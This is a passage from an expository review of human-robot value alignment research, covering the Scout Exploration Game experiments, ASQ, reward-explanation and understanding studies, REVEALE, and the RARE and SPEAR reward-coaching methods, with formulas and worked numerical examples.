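2. A planner simulates how far each candidate plan would achieve the four goals, scores the plans with the current estimate of the weights, and picks the best one.
3. Each scout proposes its own part of that plan, with or without an explanation, depending on the experimental group.
4. The commander accepts or rejects each proposal.
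5. The scouts update their estimate of the weights.
6. A scout with an accepted proposal follows it as far as the terrain allows. A scout with a rejected one makes a new plan using the updated weights and carries it out without asking again.

The last rule stops the commander from in effect controlling the scouts by rejecting routes until the right one appears. It also means the scouts have to learn something from a rejection, because they choose the replacement themselves.

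With 400 tiles and three scouts, there are 400³, or 64 million, joint plans. The planner cannot score them all, so it uses rules of thumb to pick a smaller set.

In step 3, the scouts propose the plan they currently think best, rather than the one that should tell them most about the commander's weights. Robots that learn by asking usually choose the more informative option, such as "Fast or Careful?" in the crockery example. But the most informative proposal is usually one the scouts are very unsure about, and Yuan and colleagues expected such proposals to make the scouts look unreliable and to hide what they had concluded. A best guess lets the commander spot mistakes. For example, if all three routes ignore suspicious devices and the commander's weights favour devices, the commander can tell that the scouts' estimate is wrong. This argument is plausible, but the experiment had no group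 that received the more informative proposals, so it does not show which approach teaches the scouts faster.

### Learning from the reply and from the replies not sent

The scouts begin with a weight of 0.25 on every goal. Their learning rule has two parts, one for the literal meaning of a reply and one for what the commander implied by choosing it over the other seven.

The literal part is noisily rational choice with two options. For proposal i, let f(i) be the combined features of the candidate plans that include it, and f(not i) those of the plans that leave it out. With weights w, the probability that the commander accepts is

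P(accept i | w) = exp(β₁·w·f(i)) / [exp(β₁·w·f(i)) + exp(β₁·w·f(not i))]

The scouts treat the three answers as independent and multiply their probabilities. They then move the weights a small step in the direction that makes the reply they received more likely. That direction is

g(reply) = β₁ · Σ (aᵢ − pᵢ) · (f(i) − f(not i))

where aᵢ is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection, and pᵢ is the probability of acceptance that the scouts expected. An unexpected answer therefore moves the weights further than an expected one.

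The implied part assumes that the commander is also teaching. It models someone who knows how the literal rule works and tends to choose the reply that will bring the scouts' estimate closest to the true weights w*:

q(reply | w*) = exp(−β₂·‖w + η·g(reply) − w*‖²) / Σ exp(−β₂·‖w + η·g(reply′) − w*‖²)

The sum runs over all eight replies, η is the step size, and the double bars measure distance. The scouts look for weights that make both parts likely, which gives the full update:

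new w = w + η·g(reply) + 2β₂η²·(g(reply) − average g)

The last term compares the reply the commander sent with the average over all eight replies, weighted by q. The scouts do not have the true weights needed to calculate q, so they use the result of the literal step instead. Finally, they adjust the weights so that none is negative and the total is 1.

A simplified case with one proposal shows how the literal and implied parts of the update differ. Suppose a route raises the time feature by 0.4 and lowers the device feature by 0.4, compared with plans that leave it out. With equal weights of 0.25, the scouts expect the commander to accept the route half the time. If the commander accepts, then with β₁ = 10, β₂ = 20 and η = 0.025, the literal part raises the weight on time by 0.050 and the implied part adds 0.040, bringing it to 0.34. The weight on devices falls to 0.16.

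Suppose the commander then accepts a second route of the same kind. The scouts gave this a probability of 0.67, so the literal step shrinks to 0.033. The implied step is still 0.040, because it depends on the difference between the weights after an acceptance and after a rejection, which has not changed. The implied step lets the scouts keep learning from answers they expected. This is useful if the commander is teaching, but if the commander is only judging each route on its merits, the scouts learn more from the answer than it justifies.

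The rule comes from *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), in which a teacher picks, from a random batch of training examples, the one that should bring the learner closest to the right answer. An ordinary learner treats the example as a random draw, while a teacher-aware learner also considers which answer would have led a helpful teacher to choose it over the rest of the batch. The paper proves that the teacher-aware learner improves faster under mild assumptions, and reports an advantage with both human and simulated teachers.

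In the Scout Exploration Game, all three groups of participants played with scouts that used the full two-part rule. No group had scouts that learned from literal meaning alone, so the experiment tests the explanations but adds no evidence about how much the implied part contributed.

### Choosing an explanation

The system chooses the content of an explanation separately from its form. The planner supplies the content, which includes the scouts' observations, their proposed routes and their current estimate of the weights. The form comes from fill-in-the-blank templates, each with attributes such as whether it names a target or compares the plan with an alternative.

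After every round, participants rated how satisfied they were with the latest proposals and explanations. The system used these ratings to estimate which kind of explanation the participant currently found useful. It did this with a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that tracks something changeable that it cannot observe directly. The system then filled in the template that best suited that preference.

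Some templates also have a shortened form for messages that the scouts have already sent. Yuan and colleagues took this idea from research on apes. Many chimpanzees come to invite play with a stylized raised arm, which was originally the start of a playful hit. Similarly, the scouts can shorten a full sentence about saving time to a brief signal once the commander knows what it means.

The ratings were a convenient but indirect guide, because people can be satisfied with an explanation and still misunderstand the scouts. The researchers tested understanding more directly by asking participants, every two proposals, to set four sliders to the weights they thought the scouts were using. They kept those answers for their analysis, so the system could not use them to correct a misunderstanding.

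### What the experiment found

Psychology students at two University of California campuses played the game in a web browser for course credit. The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of three groups and one of the seven sets of weights. The proposal-only group saw each route with a plain description of it. The brief-explanation group also read the route's main benefit, for example that it ranked in the top 1% of sampled routes for saving time. The full-explanation group read all of this, plus what the route would sacrifice and how the scouts' estimate of the weights had changed.

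| | Proposals only | Brief explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the introductory test | 56 | 53 | 58 |
| Also passed the attention checks | 49 | 47 | 52 |
| In the main analysis | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Average rounds played | 15.4 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Average playing time (minutes) | 20.8 | 22.5 | 32.3 |
| Rank correlation between the scouts' estimate and the true weights | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

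The last row uses Kendall's rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the goals. It is 1 if the orders match, −1 if they are opposite and about 0 if they are unrelated. Four goals form six pairs, so if there are no ties, correlations of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 mean that the scouts had on average 3.6, 4.2 and 4.5 pairs in the right order, compared with three for guessing.

Explanations helped the scouts learn. Both groups that received them did better than the proposal-only group from a quarter of the way through the game until the end (P < 0.001 at each of the four points tested). The scouts' algorithm was the same throughout, so the improvement must have come from the commanders, who gave more useful replies when they knew why a scout preferred a route.

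The scouts learned quickly, but their accuracy levelled off after about a quarter of the game, or roughly four rounds. Another twelve rounds improved it little, even though scouts in the best group still put about a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order.

Full explanations made commanders better at estimating the scouts' current weights in the second half of the game than either brief explanations or proposals alone. The advantage over brief explanations was moderate, with P values between 0.019 and 0.031. Brief explanations were better than proposals alone only at the end of the game. Commanders who saw only proposals did not improve, so watching what the scouts did was not enough to reveal their goals.

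Yet this better understanding did not significantly improve the scouts' learning. Yuan and colleagues suggest that commanders may have had no attention to spare for the extra detail after studying the map and three proposals. Or the commanders' replies may have been too coarse, since a commander with only eight options can often find the best one without understanding the scouts well. The experiment cannot distinguish between these two possibilities, but a version with richer replies could. Games also took almost ten minutes longer with full explanations than with brief ones, for about the same number of rounds.

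The researchers also asked participants how confident they were in the scouts and how likely the scouts' actions were to cause harm. The answers did not differ significantly between the groups. One reason may be that the scouts always reached their destination and were unlikely to make a disastrous mistake, so participants had little reason to distrust them, with or without an explanation.

The results call for some caution because the researchers removed outliers based on alignment, the same measure the experiment set out to compare. After the attention checks, they dropped 13 more people whose alignment results were unusually high or low: seven from the full-explanation group, four from the proposal-only group and two from the brief-explanation group. The large gap between explanations and no explanations would probably remain if they had handled outliers differently, but the smaller differences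 between full and brief explanations are less certain.

### A two-way exchange about a fixed target

Yuan and colleagues call the process bidirectional value alignment. It involves three sets of weights: the commander's true weights, the scouts' estimate of them, and the commander's idea of that estimate. The commander's replies move the scouts' estimate towards the true weights, while the scouts' explanations move the commander's idea towards their estimate. The true weights stay fixed because the researchers assigned them before play and displayed them throughout.

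Information therefore flowed both ways, but only the scouts had to change their goals. This is appropriate if the commander already knows what the mission requires, but it doesn't address the harder case of a person who hasn't yet settled on the weights. A participant who began to find the gold more appealing during the game still had to follow the percentages on the screen. To study that case, researchers would have to let people set their own weights and measure whether proposals and explanations changed those weights. They would also need to distinguish people who had learned something from people the robot had merely persuaded.

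The experiment also did not establish that better alignment improved task performance. Yuan and colleagues left that question to future work, and rank correlation is not a substitute for measuring the effect. Suppose a detour adds 0.3 to the resources feature and takes 0.2 from the time feature. With weights of 0.4 on time and 0.3 on resources, the gain of 0.09 exceeds the loss of 0.08, so the scout should take the detour. With weights of 0.6 and 0.2, the gain is 0.06 and the loss is 0.12, so the scout should not take it. Both sets of weights rank time above resources, so a scout could get the ranking right and still choose the wrong route.

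### Later work

Few studies have people judge a robot's alignment by interacting with it. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the field, discusses two in which people explored parts of a system or interacted with it to assess its alignment. The review also calls for involving people in more stages of the research.

One successor does measure task performance, although with a simulated person. In *From Strangers to Assistants*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a virtual home where a robot prepares a snack or sets a table for someone it has never met. The simulated user has hidden traits, such as being very thirsty or having a sweet tooth, and a language model uses them to choose two or four items from a short list. At first the user will not name the items, but gives hints such as "I want something sweet and crunchy".

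The robot, called FAMER, records confirmed items, infers the user's traits, and checks the information it already has before asking anything. Its questions are often small proposals, such as whether the user would like a cupcake. With N items to find, each correct item adds 1/N to the score and each wrong one subtracts half that amount. FAMER scored the maximum of 1 in nearly every episode. Two systems that could not talk to the user did worst, because they had to find the right items by trial and error. A third system, which could talk to the user but did not explicitly track the user's goals, came second and sometimes asked about items it had already delivered.

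These results show that exchanging hints and proposals can improve the work itself, at least in simulation. But the same language model, GPT-4o, plays the user and does the robot's reasoning. Both sides are therefore likely to associate "crunchy" with the same foods, which makes the hints easier to interpret than a stranger's would be. The simulated user is also instructed to confirm correct guesses, and its traits stay fixed over all three episodes. FAMER's scores also cannot be compared with the scouts' rank correlations. Gao (2022), another of the game's designers, observes in the dissertation *Bidirectional Mental State Alignment for Human-Machine Collaboration* that researchers in this field mostly test their systems on their own tasks, and calls for shared benchmarks.

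The algorithm by Li and colleagues is two-way in the same limited sense. The simulated person's estimate of the robot's belief moves towards that belief, while the belief moves towards a fixed preference. Their analysis helps explain why the commanders who understood the scouts better did not teach them more. They point out that an accurate estimate of the robot's belief is not enough for the robot to learn, because the person's actions must also keep distinguishing the true preference from the alternatives. That is hard to do with three yes-or-no answers about routes the scouts have chosen.

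The scouts cannot make this easier by telling the commander which weights they are least sure of, because they store only the average of their belief about each weight. The planner needs nothing more, since the score is a weighted sum. The scouts therefore cannot distinguish a weight of 0.25 that they have had no chance to learn about from one that many replies have confirmed.

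## Robots that say what they have learned and what is still unclear

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues introduce Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), a method that lets a robot find and report the gaps in its knowledge, which the scouts could not do. The robot looks for features that a person's demonstrations leave unclear, names them, and asks for new demonstrations that focus on them.

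### Neglected or unimportant

Consider again the person who always carries a coffee cup upright but passes a laptop at varying distances. The usual noisily rational model has a single β, which assumes that the person is equally careful about every feature. A robot with that model takes the varying distance as evidence that the laptop hardly matters. ASQ gives each feature its own β:

P(τ | w, β) ∝ exp(β₁·w₁·f₁(τ) + β₂·w₂·f₂(τ) + …)

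Here τ is one complete movement of the arm, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Each β measures how consistently the demonstrations reflect that feature's weight.

The robot has to ask because the weight and the β for the laptop appear in the formula only as a product. This product is about 0 whether the person doesn't care about the laptop (w = 0) or is concentrating on the cup (β close to 0), so more demonstrations of the same kind would not show which is true. β can also be low because the laptop always stands at the far edge of the table, where nobody gets a chance to show how to treat it.

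### Finding the gap

ASQ starts with the variance of each feature, which measures how widely its values spread across the demonstrations. People who are controlling a feature tend to keep it within a narrow range. But a range that is wide for the tilt of a cup may be narrow for distance, so the robot needs a standard of comparison for each feature. To get one, it simulates demonstrators for each combination of features they might attend to, and records each feature's typical variances when demonstrators attend to it and when they don't.

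The robot then compares every set of features that the person might have neglected:

P(set | variances) ∝ P(set) × P(variance₁ | attended or neglected) × P(variance₂ | attended or neglected) × …

Suppose there are two features: the distance from the laptop, which varied a lot, and the tilt of the cup, which hardly varied. From its simulations, the robot gives the variance in laptop distance a likelihood of 0.6 if the person neglected that feature and 0.1 if not. For the cup's tilt, the likelihoods are 0.05 and 0.5. With equal starting odds, the calculation is as follows.

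| Neglected features | Product of likelihoods | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.050 | 0.13 |
| Laptop only | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.300 | 0.78 |
| Cup only | 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.030 | 0.08 |

The robot picks the most probable set and asks about the laptop. Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the variances are independent once the robot knows which features the person neglected. Merker and colleagues acknowledge that real features are often correlated.

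The number of sets doubles with each new feature, from 16 for four features to 256 for eight. Irrelevant features also vary widely, and asking about them would waste the person's time. ASQ therefore starts by using a language model, GPT-5.2, to remove features that a typical person would not consider necessary for the task. ASQ instructs the model to also remove any feature whose relevance is unclear.

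### Asking, and learning from the answer

The robot uses a template to say what is unclear, as in "I am uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop". It then asks the person to demonstrate the task again while focusing on that distance.

In the new demonstrations, someone who is thinking about the laptop may let the cup tilt. ASQ allows for this by using a high β for the laptop and a low β for everything else, the reverse of what it uses for the original demonstrations. It then looks for a single set of weights that makes both groups of demonstrations likely.

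Suppose each demonstration either clears the laptop (feature value 1) or passes close to it (0). The person clears it in 5 of the first 10 demonstrations and in 9 of 10 new ones. If the robot pools all 20 with β = 1, the best-fitting weight is ln(14/6), or about 0.85. If it sets β to 0 for the first ten, the weight is ln(9/1), or about 2.20. The same step protects what the robot has already learned about the cup. If the person keeps the cup upright in 9 of the first 10 demonstrations but only 5 of the new ones, pooling would lower the weight from 2.20 to 0.85.

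### Tests in simulation and on a real arm

Merker and colleagues first tested ASQ on a simulated arm carrying coffee across a cluttered table. The task had four features: distance from a laptop, distance from a person, height above the table and the tilt of the cup. Simulated people gave 10 demonstrations that neglected one or two features, followed by up to five targeted ones. ASQ learned better rewards than robots that asked about random features, and its rewards were nearly as good as those of a robot that had been told which features were neglected. Its advantage varied in size but held for all six pairs of neglected features, and it remained when the team added four irrelevant objects, including an apple and a fork.

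The simulated people behaved exactly as the per-feature model assumes, which favours the method. They also cared about all four task features, so none of them was indifferent to how close the cup came to the laptop.

The researchers then ran a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, a Franka FR3, which participants guided by hand. Everyone tried three versions, in an order balanced across participants. In one, the robot only asked for demonstrations. In another, it first carried the mug based on what it had learned so far. In the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about. In each version, each participant gave three demonstrations for each of two neglected features, for a total of 216.

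| | No guidance | Robot shows its plan | Robot names the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in quality of the learned reward | −0.018 | −0.016 | +0.021 |
| Mental and physical workload | 28.1 | 28.3 | 25.6 |
| Participants who preferred it | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The first row shows the quality of the movements chosen using the learned reward, on a scale where 1 is the full range between the worst and best test movements. Only the version that named the feature produced an improvement, and its difference from each of the other versions was small but significant (p < 0.001). Workload and preference did not differ significantly, but with 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on either.

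Most of the improvement came from the reversed βs. When the researchers pooled the demonstrations without them, the ones that followed a named feature made the reward worse by 0.017, much like the others. When they applied the reversed βs to all three versions, the differences between versions were no longer significant. The question was still useful because it gave the robot a reason to use the reversed βs. Without it, the robot would have had to guess what people were attending to. Participants who heard a feature named overwhelmingly reported emphasizing it, while those who watched the robot's plan often misjudged which feature was the problem.

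Two design choices limit what the study shows. The robot always named the right feature, so the study did not test whether ASQ can find neglected features in real people's demonstrations. The experimenters also told participants that all four features mattered, so nobody had to decide whether the laptop was unimportant or merely neglected. Merker and colleagues suggest that a future robot could ask whether a feature matters before requesting demonstrations of it.

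The question was also ambiguous. Some participants took "distance to the laptop" as a request to stay as far away as possible. Others showed a safe working distance and came closer than they had without guidance. The standard deviation of this feature across participants rose from 0.062 with no guidance to 0.137 when the robot named it. The robot had said which feature it was unsure about, but not what it currently believed or what kind of answer would help.

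### How much of the reward to explain

A robot can explain a reward by giving its features and weights, by showing the behaviour that results, or by summarizing. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) compared a broad range of explanations in experiments with people. With more features, participants reported a higher workload and understood the reward less well. Giving reward information directly worked well regardless of the number of features, but participants given all or nearly all of it had a higher workload.

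Abstraction, which groups related features, helped people understand the reward more than any other method except direct information. For example, a crockery robot with separate weights for chips, cracks and spills could say that it is trying to "avoid damage". When there were many features, abstraction was also associated with a lower workload and better ratings from participants.

Sanneman's doctoral dissertation, *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023), makes explanation part of the learning process. The person teaches the robot, the robot explains what it has inferred, and the person uses the explanation to decide what to teach next. ASQ fits this pattern, although its question covers only what the robot is missing. The dissertation also reports experiments that varied how many tasks people had to do at once and how many robots shared the work. Participants gave better ratings to scenarios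 with more robots. Sanneman suggests that several robots with simple, separate plans may be easier to understand than a few robots with complicated ones.

### Measuring whether people understood

To compare explanations, researchers need to measure what people understood from them. Sanneman proposed four measures and tested them in an experiment with people. The results suggested that this understanding has two components. Feature alignment is how closely the person's features and weights match the robot's, and policy alignment is how closely the resulting behaviour matches.

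Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, used one measure of each kind. The first, feature ranking, asks people to put the features in order of importance. It then compares every pair:

feature ranking = (pairwise rankings that appear in both orders) / (pairwise rankings that appear in either order)

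Suppose the robot ranks the cup first, the laptop second and speed third, but the person thinks speed comes second and the laptop third. The two orders agree on two pairs and disagree about the laptop and speed. Together they contain four different pairwise rankings, two of which they share, so the score is 2/4, or 0.5.

The second measure, best demonstration, asks people to perform the task as the explained reward requires:

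best demonstration = 1 − (best reward − person's reward) / (best reward − worst reward)

If the crockery robot has Ana's weights and someone thinks it ranks the Middle plan highest, the score is 1 − (0.9 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.1), which is also 0.5.

Sanneman and colleagues used these measures to test whether software could choose good abstractions automatically. In one task, people saw a simplified map of rewards on a grid of 25 squares and then had to find a rewarding path across it. The software divided the squares into groups by maximizing

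information about the reward − λ × information about the exact square

where λ sets how heavily detail counts against an explanation. The second quantity is the explanation's complexity. It is zero if all squares are in one group and would be 3 bits for eight groups of equal size. The researchers also measured distortion, the average squared error that remains when someone predicts each square's reward from its group.

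After exclusions, 45 people completed the grid task. Each saw one grid with randomly scattered rewards and one where the reward fell smoothly with distance from the best square. The table gives rank correlations.

| | Random grid | Smooth grid |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion and feature ranking | −0.83 | −0.97 |
| Distortion and best demonstration | −0.68 | −0.63 |
| Complexity and workload | 0.53 | 0.23 (not significant) |

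People understood less as distortion rose. The link between complexity and workload was weaker, but significant when the researchers analysed both grids together. In a second task, with rewards based on colours, results for feature ranking still varied with distortion, but those for best demonstration did not. The explanations in this task were harder to read, and Sanneman and colleagues conclude that a good abstraction must also be displayed clearly.

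Some participants saw abstractions built on the wrong feature. On the smooth grid, for example, one version grouped squares by column, although the reward depended on distance from a point. Such groupings had more distortion for the same complexity, so people had as much to take in but learned less about the reward. The experiment measured only how well people understood a fixed reward, not how well they could then teach a robot. The scouts' full explanations had improved commanders' understanding without significantly improving what the scouts learned.

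### Using explanations to check a learned reward

Explanations can also help people find out whether a robot has learned the right reward. *Value Alignment Verification* (2021) notes that research on assistance games aims to align the robot's values with the person's, but gives no way to check that this has happened. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (2023), by Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, proposes REVEALE, a method that checks a reward and repairs it.

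The main example is a self-driving car trained on trips in which the driver stopped for people walking dogs. No dog in the data was alone. The trips therefore fit a reward for stopping only when a person and a dog appear together, one for stopping for either, and one for stopping for any object, even a plastic bag. More trips from the same source would not show which of these rewards is correct. In the researchers' simulations, when rewards were weighted sums, accuracy stopped improving after 128 trips.

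REVEALE starts with a belief over the possible rewards and repeats these steps:

1. A tester picks a situation from the training data, such as a person walking two dogs.
2. The robot gives its most probable reward for that situation and shows how much each feature contributed.
3. The tester approves or rejects the explanation. After a rejection, the tester can supply the correct one or choose between the robot's explanation and an alternative.
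4. The robot rules out rewards that conflict with the feedback and updates its belief.

The car might stop correctly in the training example while its explanation gives the dogs almost no weight. The tester can then see that the car may not stop for a dog alone, even though no such case has come up.

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, an explanation that gives each feature's signed contribution reveals the weights, so one correct explanation from the tester would determine the whole reward. Choosing between two explanations gives less information. Under idealized assumptions, each choice halves the remaining possibilities on average, so seven choices would remove about 99% of them. The simulations used 64 choices for weighted sums and 256 for more complex rewards, which is a lot to ask of a person.

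The form of the explanation made a large difference. The researchers compared signed contributions with saliency maps, which show how strongly each feature affects the reward but not in which direction. The table shows the average penalty (lower is better) in two simulated tasks when the tester chose between explanations.

| | Person and dogs | Lava |
|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 4.19 | 7.72 |
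| Signed contributions | 2.01 | 2.50 |
| Saliency maps | 15.6 | 5.50 |
| Best possible | 2.00 | 2.50 |

Results on the dog task were much worse with saliency maps than with no explanations. The maps showed that dogs were important, but not whether the car should stop for them, so a tester could approve a map even when the robot had the preference backwards.

Mahmud and colleagues report no study with people, and their analysis assumes that testers never make mistakes. When rewards are weighted sums, the method gives zero probability to any reward that conflicts with one answer, so a single mistake could rule out the correct reward. The noisily rational model avoids this by treating an unexpected answer as unlikely but not impossible. Real testers would probably make mistakes more often as the number of features grew, given Sanneman and Shah's findings.

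### A feature the robot does not have

In the lava task, the training data contained no lava, but the robot had a feature for it, so its explanation could show that lava had the wrong weight. Without that feature, lava would not have appeared in the explanation. ASQ has the same limit, because it chooses its questions from a list of features that someone has already supplied.

Suppose Ana is keeping the cup away from handwritten notes, and the robot has no feature for notes. If the notes always lie beside the laptop, the cup's distance from the laptop will hardly vary. A robot using ASQ will conclude that Ana was attending to the laptop and won't ask her anything. If the robot says that it keeps the cup upright and away from the laptop, Ana will probably agree, since that describes what she did. The mistake will appear only when someone moves the notes.

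If the notes move between demonstrations, the distance from the laptop will vary and the robot will ask about the laptop. Even if Ana answers honestly and carefully, the robot will become more certain about the laptop and still carry coffee over her notes. Measures of understanding would not detect the problem, because they compare Ana's idea of the robot's reward with the reward the robot actually has. She could score 1 on both feature ranking and best demonstration.

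Filtering can create a similar gap, because ASQ's language model keeps only features that would matter to a typical person. If Ana has an heirloom bowl on the table, the robot may be able to measure its distance from the bowl and still never ask about it.

Showing the robot's behaviour can expose some of these gaps, since Ana would notice a cup passing over her notes whether or not the robot had a word for them. Some participants in the Franka study preferred to see the robot's plan because it gave them a specific movement to correct. Comparing preferences between behaviours can also help. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the kind of agreement score that helped practitioners tune the Lunar Lander reward, and a low score could mean that a feature is missing. But the examples have to differ in that feature, and the score would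 not show which feature it was. Ana would still have to name the notes, and the robot would need a way to add them to its reward, which neither ASQ nor REVEALE provides.

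## A robot that fills gaps in a person's understanding of the task

The robots described so far learned the reward function from a person who knew it. Sometimes the robot has the more complete reward function, as with the heirloom plates and the visiting helper. *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning* (Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes, 2019) introduces a method for this case called Reward Augmentation and Repair through Explanation (RARE). A robot using RARE infers which part of the reward function a person seems to be missing and explains it to them while they work together.

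### A sensible person with a piece missing

RARE assumes that people plan well. If someone makes a poor move, the robot concludes that they are planning with an incomplete reward function rather than reasoning badly.

The paper's example is a small grid with a reward of +10 in the top left corner and +100 in the top right. Reaching either corner ends the task. Someone who knows about both rewards should head right. If a person heads left, a robot that assumes they are reasoning well can infer that they don't know about the +100.

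RARE assumes that a person's only possible mistake is not knowing about a reward. Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes, in *An Explainable Reinforcement Learning Approach for Enabling Robots to Coach Humans*, explain that this restriction keeps the problem manageable. The person either knows about a reward or treats it as zero, so n rewards give 2ⁿ possible understandings, which comes to four for the grid.

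### One model for each understanding

For each possible understanding of the task, RARE trains the policy that would be best if the rewards the person knows about were the only ones. It then uses that policy to build a hidden Markov model, which gives the probability that a person with that understanding would take a particular path.

Suppose the person starts midway between the corners and takes two steps left. Assume people heading for a corner step towards it 90% of the time, and people who know of neither reward step left half the time. With equal starting odds, Bayes' rule gives the following beliefs.

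| What the person knows | Probability of two steps left | Robot's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Neither reward | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Only the +10 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Only the +100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Both rewards | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The robot is 98% sure that the person doesn't know about the +100, which is the part that matters, but it is still unsure whether they know about the +10.

RARE itself scores the models with a different formula:

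score of model i = exp(P(path | model i)) / Σ exp(P(path | model j))

This separates the models much less sharply. In the example, "only the +10" scores 0.40 and "both rewards" scores 0.18. A probability cannot exceed 1, so no model can score more than e (about 2.7) times as much as another, however clear the evidence. Long paths make this worse because they usually have a tiny probability under every model, which makes the scores nearly equal.

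### When to interrupt, and what to say

The robot also has its own share of the task, so it must decide whether an explanation is worth the time. RARE treats this decision as a POMDP. The hidden part of the state is a list with a yes-or-no entry for each reward, recording whether the person knows it. The robot can take a physical action or explain a reward. Explaining a reward changes its entry to "yes", which changes what the person is likely to do next.

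In the grid, telling the person about the +100 gains 90 points if they didn't know about it. If interrupting them lost 5 points, it would be worthwhile once the robot thought there was more than about a 6% chance that they didn't know. If the right-hand corner were worth only 12 points, the robot should not interrupt.

To choose what to explain, RARE searches for the single most valuable missing piece:

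1. It simulates the rest of the task as the person would play it, and records the true reward they would earn.
2. It adds one missing reward to the person's understanding, trains a new policy and simulates the task again. It repeats this for each missing reward.
3. It picks the addition that raises the true total most.
4. It fills in a template that names the person's next action, the failure it would lead to and the reason.

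Adding one piece at a time keeps the message short, but the search can miss problems that involve two pieces. Suppose a person is about to take a corridor with a hidden hazard, their second choice has one too, and only the longest route is safe. Learning about either hazard alone would not get them to safety. Neither addition raises the total, so the search finds nothing for the robot to say.

### The Sudoku study

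Tabrez and colleagues tested RARE with 26 people, who each played a colour version of Sudoku with a Sawyer, an industrial robot arm. The board had 36 squares, and the blocks came in six colours. No row could contain the same colour twice, and blocks of the same colour could not touch, even diagonally. The person and the robot filled the board from opposite sides and met in the middle, where early choices could leave no legal move.

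Players first put their chosen block in a staging area and did a multiplication problem, which gave the robot time to speak. They could then place the block or put it back. One group heard only that the move would make the game fail, while the other also heard which rule the move would eventually break. Players could not move a block once it was on the board, so anyone who ignored a correct warning lost the game.

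Of the 10 players who received warnings without reasons, 8 lost, compared with 2 of the 10 who received reasons. The other six people made no mistakes, so the robot never interrupted them. After the game, participants rated the robot on seven-point scales.

| | All three groups | Reasons and bare warnings | Reasons and no interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | p < 0.004 | p < 0.009 | p = 0.013 |
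| Intelligence | p < 0.005 | p = 0.225 | p = 0.003 |
| Sociability | p = 0.1 | not significant | not significant |

Players who heard reasons found the robot significantly more helpful than the other two groups did. They also rated it as more intelligent than the uninterrupted players did, but not significantly more intelligent than players who heard warnings without reasons did. The uninterrupted players are a poor comparison group because they were the players who made no mistakes, and the robot had never advised them.

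The difference in lost games is large, but the groups were tiny. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives p = 0.02, and a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 16 to 80 percentage points. The researchers had expected bare warnings to slow players down, not to fail. All the participants were aged 18 to 30 and had backgrounds in science or engineering.

The players' comments support the result. Several who heard warnings without explanations said they didn't trust the robot because it gave no reason. Of the two who lost despite hearing reasons, one was too absorbed to take in what the robot said, and the other had started to see it as a competitor.

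The study provides less evidence about whether RARE diagnoses people correctly. Everyone had learned the rules and practised them on test puzzles before the game, so a player who was told that a move would break the row rule already knew that rule. The player had failed to foresee a consequence several moves ahead, which is a planning error, and RARE assumes people don't make those. The explanations seem to have worked because they gave people a reason to take the warning seriously, and they might have worked equally well without any model of what each player knew.

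### SPEAR, which looks for the right words

In *Autonomous Policy Explanations for Effective Human-Machine Teaming*, Tabrez (2024) describes RARE in retrospect as slow, limited to one mistake at a time and lacking in context. For example, a first-time visitor during a fire may not know where Conference Room 3 is, but can act on being told that the north half of the building is burning.

SPEAR (Single-shot Policy Elicitation for Augmenting Rewards) is designed to find messages of the second sort. Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes (2021) introduced it in *One-shot Policy Elicitation via Semantic Reward Manipulation*, and Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes (2025) added studies with people in *Single-shot policy explanation to improve task performance via semantic reward coaching*. SPEAR starts from an estimate of the person's reward function and simulates what they would do. It marks the states where the person's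 total reward falls below a threshold the designer sets, then looks for the set of phrases with the lowest total weight that covers every marked state.

Each phrase comes with a yes-or-no test, such as whether a state lies in the centre hallway. SPEAR chooses among the phrases with an integer program, an optimization problem whose variables must be whole numbers:

minimize Σⱼ cⱼxⱼ + L · Σₖ Σⱼ vₖⱼxⱼ

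subject to Σⱼ uᵢⱼxⱼ ≥ 1 for every marked state i

Here xⱼ is 1 if the robot uses phrase j and 0 if not, and cⱼ is the cost of the phrase, such as its length. uᵢⱼ is 1 if the phrase covers marked state i, and vₖⱼ is 1 if it covers step k of the route the person should take. L is a large penalty for warning people away from the safe route.

Suppose there are two fires in the centre hallway, one near Conference Room 3 and one by the lift. The safe route has three steps in the north half of the building. If cost is the number of words and L is 100, the options compare as follows.

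| Places named in the warning | Words | Steps of the safe route covered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the centre hallway" | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| "near Conference Room 3" and "by the lift" | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| "the north half" | 3 | 3 | 303 |

SPEAR would warn about the centre hallway, even though most of it is not on fire. The overstatement is deliberate because a broader warning can be easier to act on and still lead to the right route. If every available message covers part of the safe route, SPEAR penalizes the overlapping states, plans a different route and tries again. A person might walk further because the robot cannot describe the shorter route.

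In tests on simulated buildings, SPEAR could choose from nearly 10,000 phrases within 50 seconds. An earlier method by Hayes and Shah, which required an exact description, took one to two minutes with 10 phrases. SPEAR's running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of phrases. But if designers allow every combination of n basic phrases, there are 2ⁿ − 1 to choose from, so 13 basic phrases give 8,191.

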